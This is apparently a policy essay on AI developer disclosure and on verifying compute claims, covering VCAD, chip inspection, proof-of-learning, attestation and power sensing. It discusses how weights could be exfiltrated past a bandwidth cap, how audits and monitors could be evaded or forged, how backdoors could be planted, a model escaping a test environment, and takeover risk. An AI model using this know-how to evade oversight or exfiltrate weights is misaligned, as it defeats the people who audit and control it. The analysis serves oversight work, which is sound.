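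*Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examines the effects of a 2007 American law that required sponsors of clinical trials to post their results. It uses 24,608 yearly observations of company drug projects from 2002 to 2012. After the law, companies were about 5% more likely to suspend a project, and they started fewer new ones.

Many other things changed around 2007, so Hsu and colleagues needed a comparison group. University researchers had been disclosing more about their trials since medical journals announced their registration policy in 2004, so companies working on diseases with many university trials already had much of this information. The law should have mattered more for diseases for which companies ran most of the trials, and suspensions did rise more for those diseases. Hsu and colleagues tested whether the 2008 financial crisis explained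 the difference and concluded that it did not, but the two groups of diseases may have differed in other ways.

After the law, companies directed their investment more efficiently, and patients had fewer serious adverse events. But fewer projects meant fewer possible treatments. A company that stops a project early saves money, even if society would have benefited from another attempt.

These studies suggest that competitors learn most from information about a shared technology, which supports more caution about disclosing methods than about disclosing dates or total compute. They probably understate what an AI developer would lose by publishing a success. Drug companies have strong patents, and the FDA typically gives a newly approved drug at least five years of exclusive rights, whereas AI developers rely heavily on secrecy. The studies also cover failures and finished trials, so they cannot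 show how rivals would react to a loss curve that changes every day.

### How much would leak

The AI Futures Project guesses that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under its scheme for total research transparency. It guesses about 47% for filtered transparency, in which the public gets redacted reports, and 14% for algorithmic security, in which researchers stay on site and cannot communicate with the outside world.

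These guesses are weak. The group calls them very rough, says its members are not security experts, and would like security experts to make their own. It does not say how long the leaks would take, although a method that leaks after two weeks helps a rival far more than one that leaks after two years. The figures also depend on how much progress comes from better model designs, which would be published under total transparency, and how much comes from large datasets, which would stay partly secret. None of the schemes exists, so nobody can check the figures against experience.

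The ranking of the three schemes is more believable than the percentages, because each scheme discloses less than the one before. If the percentages were right, replacing redacted reports with total transparency would increase leakage by only 20 percentage points. None of the figures applies to a rule that covers only dates, compute and incidents, because developers would not have to publish their algorithms.

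To protect model weights, the group relies partly on its cap of one megabyte per second on outgoing data. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the most that could leave in a day is

86,400 × 1 megabyte ≈ 86 gigabytes

At one megabyte per second, sending a terabyte (a million megabytes) would take 11.6 days. A trillion weights would take 23 days at two bytes each, but engineers can often compress them to half a byte each with a modest loss of quality, cutting the time to under six days. A thief who bought only a tenth of the capacity, to attract less attention, would need about two months to send the compressed weights.

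The cap can therefore only be one layer of defence. A thief could disguise the weights as ordinary research data, and the cap doesn't stop anyone from carrying out a disk. The finished weights also have to be sent over a much faster connection to the data centres that serve customers, and a thief could attack those data centres instead. The cap also doesn't protect methods. A 100-page description of how to train a model is perhaps 300 kilobytes, which would get out in a third of a second.

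### Announcing a discovery without the method

A company can disclose a dangerous finding without publishing the details. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government first and consulted it "on what to disclose and when". They did not name any algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

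The statement resembles the notice of a new capability that Ball and Kokotajlo proposed in 2024. Defenders can act on it without knowing which algorithm is weak, because the remedy is the same in each case: switching to the newer post-quantum standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. Both companies moved up their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that the statement strongly suggests no cryptographic catastrophe is imminent.

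Attackers now also know that the flaws exist, that they are in the mathematics rather than in a particular piece of software, and that an AI model can help find them. A state with capable models of its own has a good reason to start looking. The companies argue in their defence that laboratories in other countries could make similar discoveries anyway, so defenders benefit from an early start. Withholding the dates probably helps a little, because the dates would show rivals when the unreleased models became capable of this work. It also prevents the public from working out how long it took to be told.

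Secrecy about the method causes other problems. In July, Anthropic published its attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and explained in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that the findings did not affect any systems in use. According to a cryptography blog post, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), such an attack is extremely easy to verify because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. In December, outsiders had no code to run, and security staff with many systems to update couldn't tell which ones to fix first.

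The lack of detail left room for confusion. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the National Security Agency called the discoveries a significant threat on 2 December, but the same day it said in a joint statement with two other federal bodies that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Bitcoin rose about 3% after the companies' statement and lost the gain by mid-afternoon, although the companies hadn't said in it whether the flaws affected bitcoin.

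Announcing a finding without the method would be less useful when most people have no way to protect themselves from the danger. If a model had found a new way to make a biological weapon, for example, most people could do little with the warning, and a few might take it as encouragement. It would be better to tell officials and the people who can develop a defence first, and to tell the public once it can do something useful.

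### Tests that companies might avoid

A company that must publish its results can avoid bad news by not running the test. Suppose that a test costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of finding a serious fault. Finding the fault early would save the company $30 million, so the expected saving is $3 million and the test is worth running. If the company also had to publish the fault immediately and lost $25 million in sales, the expected saving would fall to

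0.10 × ($30 million − $25 million) = $0.5 million

The expected saving is less than the cost of the test, so a company that cared only about money would skip it. If the company could fix the fault before publishing and lost only $10 million in sales, the expected saving would be $2 million, and it would again choose to run the test. These figures are invented, but they show why allowing a short delay for repairs can lead to more testing.

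A company might also put off an expensive test because a rival will soon publish the answer. Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues found signs of this in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, which studied the 2017 Final Rule that tightened reporting requirements for American trial results. After the rule, the share of completed Phase II trials with results within two years rose from 68% to 78%, and from 60% to 75% for unsuccessful trials. But the median length of a Phase II trial increased from about 700 to 900 days. The average number of sites, such as hospitals treating participants, still active two years into a cancer trial fell from about eight to fewer than four.

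Most of these figures compare trials before and after the rule, so rising costs or new technology could explain part of the change, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Their more direct evidence is that from 2017, but not before, companies were less likely to start a Phase II trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported results. Other economists have found that sponsors started more trials, mostly of existing drugs, after regulators extended reporting requirements to unapproved drugs. The overall effect on investment is therefore uncertain.

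Waiting by AI companies would be good if it slowed a reckless race, but not if every company left the safety tests to someone else. The simplest remedy is to require certain tests of every frontier model, so that a missing result is as visible as a bad one. An outside evaluator could run the most sensitive tests.

A fixed list cannot include dangers that nobody has thought of, and companies need the freedom to look for those without publicizing each attempt. They could report exploratory tests only to an evaluator, which would alert officials if a result crossed a danger threshold. Charnock and colleagues note that confidential reviews make developers less averse to scrutiny. They also argue that looking for problems is in a developer's interest, because it can then deal with them before they cause an incident. This is true of faults that would come to light anyway, but less so of those a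 company could expect to stay hidden.

### Publishing and private exchange

Companies could avoid some of these risks by informing only each other, but that is more likely to cause antitrust problems than publishing. Belfield argues that giving sensitive commercial information to the public or to a government should not raise antitrust concerns, while sharing it privately with selected competitors may. If two developers privately exchanged the dates of their next runs, they could space out their releases to avoid competing, and customers would not know why prices stayed high. Publishing the dates would let customers and smaller developers use them too.

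Competitors can coordinate through public announcements, so publishing is not a complete defence against a charge of collusion. If a company promised to delay its next run on the condition that its rivals delayed theirs, a competition authority might see the promise as an offer of a deal. Reporting what the company has already done carries less of this risk.

Some information, such as the details of a security measure or an unfixed fault, is too dangerous to publish but useful to other developers. Belfield suggests that companies share only the security information that is necessary, or share it through a third party or a government. For example, an evaluator that learned how one company's model had escaped from a test environment could warn other developers about the fault without revealing that company's costs or release plans.

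## Checking that disclosures are true

Whether an outsider can confirm a disclosure depends on what it covers. Compute leaves physical traces in chip sales and electricity use. Checking a log-perplexity or an evaluation score requires running the model. Incidents are the hardest to confirm, because a company that reports none may have had none, missed them or hidden them.

Most of the recent research therefore deals with compute. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that people can verify now or soon. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, judges that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy. Both can be right, because checking a company that opens its records is mostly accounting, while catching one determined to deceive takes tools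 that researchers are still building.

### Verified compute allocation disclosure

The AI Futures Project proposes VCAD as a first step towards pacing AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains that an auditor must establish both that the compute they can see is used as the company claims and that the company has no other compute. Nearly every kind of restriction depends on both. To check Anthropic's promised 14-day wait, for example, an auditor would need to know that none of the company's chips were running the new model for research.

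Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out the procedure in detail.

1. **Logging.** The company records every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. Entries for research jobs also include the code and datasets, and point to any AI agents or further jobs that the job started.
2. **Weighting.** Companies own several generations of chips, so staff convert the hours into a common unit, such as the equivalent hours on an Nvidia H100.
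3. **Classifying.** AI systems and people sort the jobs by whether they help to make models more capable. Staff also estimate how much compute sat idle.
4. **Publication.** The company publishes the allocation, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, conversion ratios and estimated error. It also describes about 30 projects that it classified as non-capabilities work, drawn at random in proportion to their compute.
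5. **Auditing.** An independent auditor verifies the figures, and the published report lists any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve.

How a company weights different chips can matter as much as how it logs their use. Suppose a company uses 100,000 old chips to serve customers and 100,000 new ones for research. If one new chip counts as two old ones, research takes 67% of the compute. If it counts as three, research takes 75%, even though the chips are used in the same way. New chips outperform old ones by much more on some tasks than on others, so either ratio could be defensible. Readers need to see the ratio and check that it stays the same from one report to the next.

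Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Under this rule, a company could not improve its safety figure by relabelling instruction-following training as safety work. They admit that the boundary is hard to define and has many edge cases. The random sample of projects would at least let outside experts see how the company had drawn it.

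Their example shows a company's allocation before and after it shifts compute away from capabilities research:

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer data that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Software that checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that does not improve capabilities | 4% | 11% |
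| Idle | 7% | 7% |

This shift, called compute reallocation, is the second half of the proposal. The chips keep running, and many earn money from customers, so a company would lose less than if it switched them off. Lifland prefers slowing research to only delaying training runs, because researchers who keep improving their methods during a delay can make a sudden leap when it ends. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. They think the delay would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to put stronger policies in place. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

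Dean and Larsen want companies to report through a channel that carries penalties for false statements. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and move to financial disclosures, where a lie could be much more expensive. They expect executives who had to sign such a report to check their own company more carefully. But executives could still lie, staff could hide work from them, and a company could gradually adopt flattering classifications without anyone intending to deceive.

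They also concede that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to evade verification. They argue that further auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under that pressure. Nobody has built such a system, so this forecast deserves much less weight than a measured error rate.

### What an error of 6% means

Suppose that a company runs a million chips for 90 days and that the 6% is a share of its total compute. At 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, the error comes to

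1,000,000 × 90 × 24 = 2.16 billion chip-hours

0.06 × 2.16 billion ≈ 130 million chip-hours

130 million × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP

This is almost twice California's threshold and 19 times the European one. An auditor could correctly certify the report as accurate to within 6% and still miss a training run that the law covers. To rule out a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP at this company, the auditor would have to get the error down to about 3.2%. If the company had five million chips, the error would have to be down to 0.64%.

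The calculation assumes the worst case, in which the whole error comes from a single training run. That run would occupy 60,000 chips continuously for three months, and an auditor is more likely to notice one job of that size than thousands of small jobs in the wrong category. Misclassified small jobs matter less for a compute threshold, though they could still add up to a lot of research.

Whether a margin of 6 percentage points is good enough also depends on the question. It is easily enough to tell a company that spends 66% of its compute on capabilities research from one that spends 20%. It is poor for enforcing a 15% cap, since a company that reports 15% could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the rule allows. It is too imprecise for the smaller categories, because a reported 4% for other research could be anything from zero to 10%. A company that wanted credit for a small increase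 in safety work would need a more precise audit.

### Inspecting chips

An auditor who relies on a company's own logs needs a way to check that they are complete. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme in which the chips themselves record evidence. At random moments, built-in software would hash the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory and store the hash for inspectors. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, including its data, settings and checkpoints. An inspector who found a hash could then ask for the transcript of the run that produced it. Governments would track advanced chips from the factory so that inspectors knew which ones a company owned. This is feasible because very few factories make them.

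Inspectors would need to examine only a small sample. Suppose that a company owns a million chips and uses 100,000 of them for the 90-day run. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of saving at least one in 30 days. A chip picked at random therefore has a 0.1 × 0.95 = 9.5% chance of holding evidence of the run from that period. With 24 chips, the chance of finding some is

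1 − (1 − 0.095)^24 ≈ 0.91

Shavit also estimated what it would take to catch any run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

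The arithmetic is encouraging, but it depends on the rest of the scheme working, and Shavit presented the scheme as a set of open problems. Companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Nobody had a simple way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt until researchers found one.

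A developer could also keep a run below a legal threshold on paper by splitting it into smaller jobs. Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud providers could probably detect customers who do this to avoid regulation, but a developer that owns its data centres has no cloud provider to detect it.

### Repeating part of the training

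A transcript is useful only if inspectors can tell a real one from a fake. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed a method in which the developer records its checkpoints and the data it used between them, and a checker repeats some stretches of the training to see whether they lead from one checkpoint to the next. The method aims to make faking the record take at least as much computation as honest training, so that developers have nothing to gain by faking it.

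The method did not achieve this. Within months, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) showed that a forger could produce an acceptable record with far less computation than training the model would take. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) reported further weaknesses.

Newer schemes make the checks less predictable. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer first posts a hash of its checkpoints. The checker then chooses which stretches of training to repeat using a random number generated after the hash is posted, such as one from the next entry in a public ledger. The developer can then delete everything the checker did not pick, which saves a lot of storage. In *OVIG* (2026), a committee similarly repeats recorded stretches on its own chips.

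Random checks are good at finding large frauds but can easily miss small ones. If a developer had faked 50 of the 1,000 stretches of a training run, a checker who repeated 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. If the developer had faked only one stretch, the chance would be 6%. Small frauds matter because a developer can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off, with only a few pieces of training data.

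In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) at the company Gensyn made every step of a training run exactly repeatable. Normally, an honest repeat gives slightly different weights. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and different chips add in different orders. A checker therefore has to accept small mismatches, which leaves some room for forgery. The Gensyn team fixed the order of every addition, so an ordinary graphics card or even a laptop can replay any one step and get exactly the same result. Many volunteers could together replay the whole run, which no single machine could do alone.

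Researchers trained a model with 1.61 billion weights on 48 H100 chips in 29.5 days. Their method was about five times slower than ordinary training. Using less precise arithmetic kept it from being even slower, but left the model's log-perplexity about 0.2 worse than a conventional version's after 400 billion tokens. That difference is larger than the gap on the OpenAI scale between GPT-4 and the first model to produce groundbreaking mathematics, although the two scores come from different texts.

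The 90-day example run would use roughly 80,000 times as much compute as OPEN-1B. If the slowdown stayed the same, the run would take 450 days instead of 90, or cost $2.2 billion instead of $432 million at $2 per chip-hour, which no company in a race would accept. Donaghy and colleagues expect to reduce the cost, and a company could give its data to an auditor instead of publishing everything as they did. So far, though, exact replay has only been demonstrated on a small model.

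### Certificates and proofs

Some chips can already certify what software they are running. In confidential computing, the code runs in a protected part of the machine, and the hardware signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the code. Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that outsiders can compare the certificate with a fingerprint of the published source code, and that public logs let them check later what ran on a given day. OpenAI said in November that it was testing the technique to keep customers' prompts private, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have written papers about it.

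A developer could use the same certificates to show that its chips were running approved logging software. This would make the first step of VCAD much more trustworthy, but only for the chips that the auditor knew about. Shavit notes that somebody with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its attestation, and a company has that access to its own chips. Inspectors would still need to examine the chips for tampering, most of which leaves visible damage.

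Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that rival governments would not trust certificates that depend on commercial suppliers. His draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on AI risk, instead proposes putting simple recording devices on the network cables between machines. The devices would give inspectors only hashes of the traffic, while the company kept the data. Inspectors could later pick random samples for analysis in a sealed on-site facility, which would release only an answer in a form both sides had agreed on. Cankaya's targets are for the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. He invites experts to find faults in the design.

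Cankaya also doubts that totals such as a model's training compute, or the share of compute used for training, would be enough to catch covert development. If he is right, VCAD alone could not support a treaty between the United States and China. It could still inform the public about companies that auditors, courts and their own employees can hold to account.

Cryptographic proofs would require less trust in hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove that this model produced a given answer. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with pacing rules. An evaluator could use them to confirm that customers receive the same model it tested. The proofs do not cover how the company trained the model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic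 open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times the normal computation. A set of tests that cost $10,000 to run might therefore cost $700,000 to $950,000 to prove, so an evaluator would probably ask for proofs of only a small sample of answers.

### Measuring electricity

A sensor on a power cable can measure power use even if the company's software or chips report false data. Training also produces a recognisable pattern in power use, because thousands of chips repeatedly calculate, exchange results and update the weights together.

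In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded 930 five-second samples of the power draw of one Nvidia H200 chip as it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested software that learned only what the permitted work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the short periods in which a chip was doing prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When the chip alternated between permitted work and training, the software caught all 188 episodes of training, typically within three seconds.

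It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is hardly a nuisance for one chip, but at the same rate a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce

100,000 × 24 / 8.8 ≈ 273,000 false alarms a day

One alarm is too few to estimate the rate well. Inspectors could also ignore isolated alarms, because a real training run should set off thousands of sensors at once. The more serious weakness is that somebody has to record the permitted work first. If the operator corrupts that recording, the system can miss hidden training without any sign of a fault.

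Electricity use is much less informative about how much computation took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) estimates how much hidden computation power readings cannot rule out, as a fraction of the machine's capacity. For Nvidia A100 chips, the worst-case fraction was 1.16. It can exceed 1 because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. The energy for one operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules, depending mostly on the number format, so the same energy use is consistent with very different amounts of computation. The worst case combines assumptions that might not all hold at once, but Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that still hid at least 0.41 of the machine's capacity.

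The figure fell to 0.059 if inspectors could also repeat the declared work under the same conditions and the company accepted other restrictions. At a large company, even that fraction is a lot of computation. A million chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second could perform about 7.8 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, and 5.9% of that is 4.6 × 10^26, more than the whole example run. The measurements come from an older chip, so the fraction may differ on newer chips.

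The two sets of results are compatible. Kimpson's alarm uses the detailed pattern of the current and was tested against five particular disguises, while the bound uses only total energy and covers any disguise that is physically possible. The tests suggest that sensors would catch many cheats, but the bound suggests that inspectors should not rely on a power meter alone to certify a compute total.

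All these researchers measured individual chips, which requires access to the building. Less is known about what could be learned from a meter on a whole data centre. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) studies this using simulated signals. In them, serving customers produces more power than training in the relevant frequency range, but its rhythm is much less distinct. Another option is to use the readings chips already report about themselves. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) assembled 93 training jobs for this purpose, 59 of them disguised, along with 59 other jobs. Collecting these readings adds no overhead, but Kimpson and colleagues object that they come from hardware the operator controls.

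Satellites can show that a large data centre exists and roughly how much power it could use, but not what its chips are calculating. Outside estimates of a model's training compute can be wrong by a factor of 30.

### Combining several checks

Every one of these methods has a gap, so Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose using six largely independent layers:

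1. security features inside the chips, which log what they do;
2. devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
3. sensors that measure quantities such as power, combined with repeats of the declared work;
4. programmes for whistleblowers;
5. interviews with staff;
6. the work of national intelligence agencies.

Complete versions of the layers would have to confirm that the company has described its declared work accurately, that its models have the properties it claims, that known data centres are running no other work, and that there are no secret data centres. Satellite images and public information would add weaker evidence.

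The benefit of combining layers depends on how independently they fail. If a violation had a 30% chance of getting past each of three independent layers, it would have a 2.7% chance of getting past all three. But sensors and certificates would both miss a violation at a data centre that inspectors didn't know about. Staff might know about the data centre, which is a good reason to include layers that depend on them.

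Baker and colleagues describe a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that cheaters could get around the first three layers until there is much more research and testing. The layers that depend on people could start with little preparation. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could expose trade secrets and concentrate power, and they would limit it to projects that use thousands of chips for months.

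This verification scheme was designed for governments that may be determined to cheat. A company's disclosures to the public in its own country are easier to check, because an auditor can compare the company's logs with chip invoices, electricity bills and cloud contracts from firms that would risk prosecution by falsifying them.

Someone still has to audit the disclosures. Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that California's legislature has passed SB 813, a bill to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. Stan also reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 worth of AI tokens, on credits that OpenAI paid for. If audits cost that much, a disclosure rule should specify who pays, and preferably prevent the company being audited from setting the auditor's budget.

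### Scores, incidents and whistleblowers

An auditor can confirm a log-perplexity score fairly easily by running the checkpoint on a secret text. Evaluation results take more judgement to check. An embedded evaluator can repeat a test and confirm the checkpoint's identity with a hash, but a low score may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough to draw out the ability, which no certificate or sensor can rule out. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so even a correct result may come from an outdated test.

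The absence of incidents is harder still to confirm. An auditor with access to complete records could read a random sample of test runs. If 3,000 runs contained no incident, the auditor could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1 in 1,000. Across the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched in July, that rate would allow up to 141 incidents, far more than the three it found. Sampling can show that incidents are not common, but it is a poor way to find rare, serious incidents. It also cannot find incidents in records the auditor never received, such as the set of transcripts that Anthropic overlooked until August.

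An employee who knows that managers left out a bad test result, or that a team ran an experiment outside the logging system, can report it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. If each person who knew had an independent 3% chance of reporting it, a secret among 100 people would have a 95% chance of coming out, and a secret among ten people only 26%. These figures are only illustrative, because real employees influence one another, but they suggest that whistleblowers are more likely to expose a hidden training run, which needs many engineers, than one embarrassing score that a few people saw.

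As companies hand more work to AI agents, fewer people may know about each project, which would weaken this check. Baker and colleagues also have confidential reports in mind, so the public would learn only what the recipient passed on.

### What outsiders can confirm

| Information | What outsiders can check now | What needs an auditor on site | What rests on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of a training run | Whether the dates fit the size of the cluster and the later release | When the run started and ended | The reasons for a delay |
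| Total compute | A rough estimate from chips, power and satellite images | Logs, invoices and samples of chips | That the company has no compute the auditor doesn't know about |
| Compute allocation | Very little | Job records, chip weights and classifications | Borderline classifications, and an error that could exceed a legal threshold |
| Log-perplexity | Scores of models whose weights are public | Scores of unreleased checkpoints on a secret text | That the company has no better checkpoint |
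| Training data and methods | Fully open runs such as OPEN-1B | Repeats of randomly chosen stretches | That the stretches nobody repeated are genuine |
| Evaluation results | Tests of released models | Repeats of the tests on unreleased models | That testers tried hard enough and the company reported every relevant result |
| Reported incidents | Evidence from victims and public traces | Transcripts and security logs | That the company's account is complete |
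| Absence of incidents | Nothing | Random samples of complete records | Almost everything, with whistleblowers as the main check |
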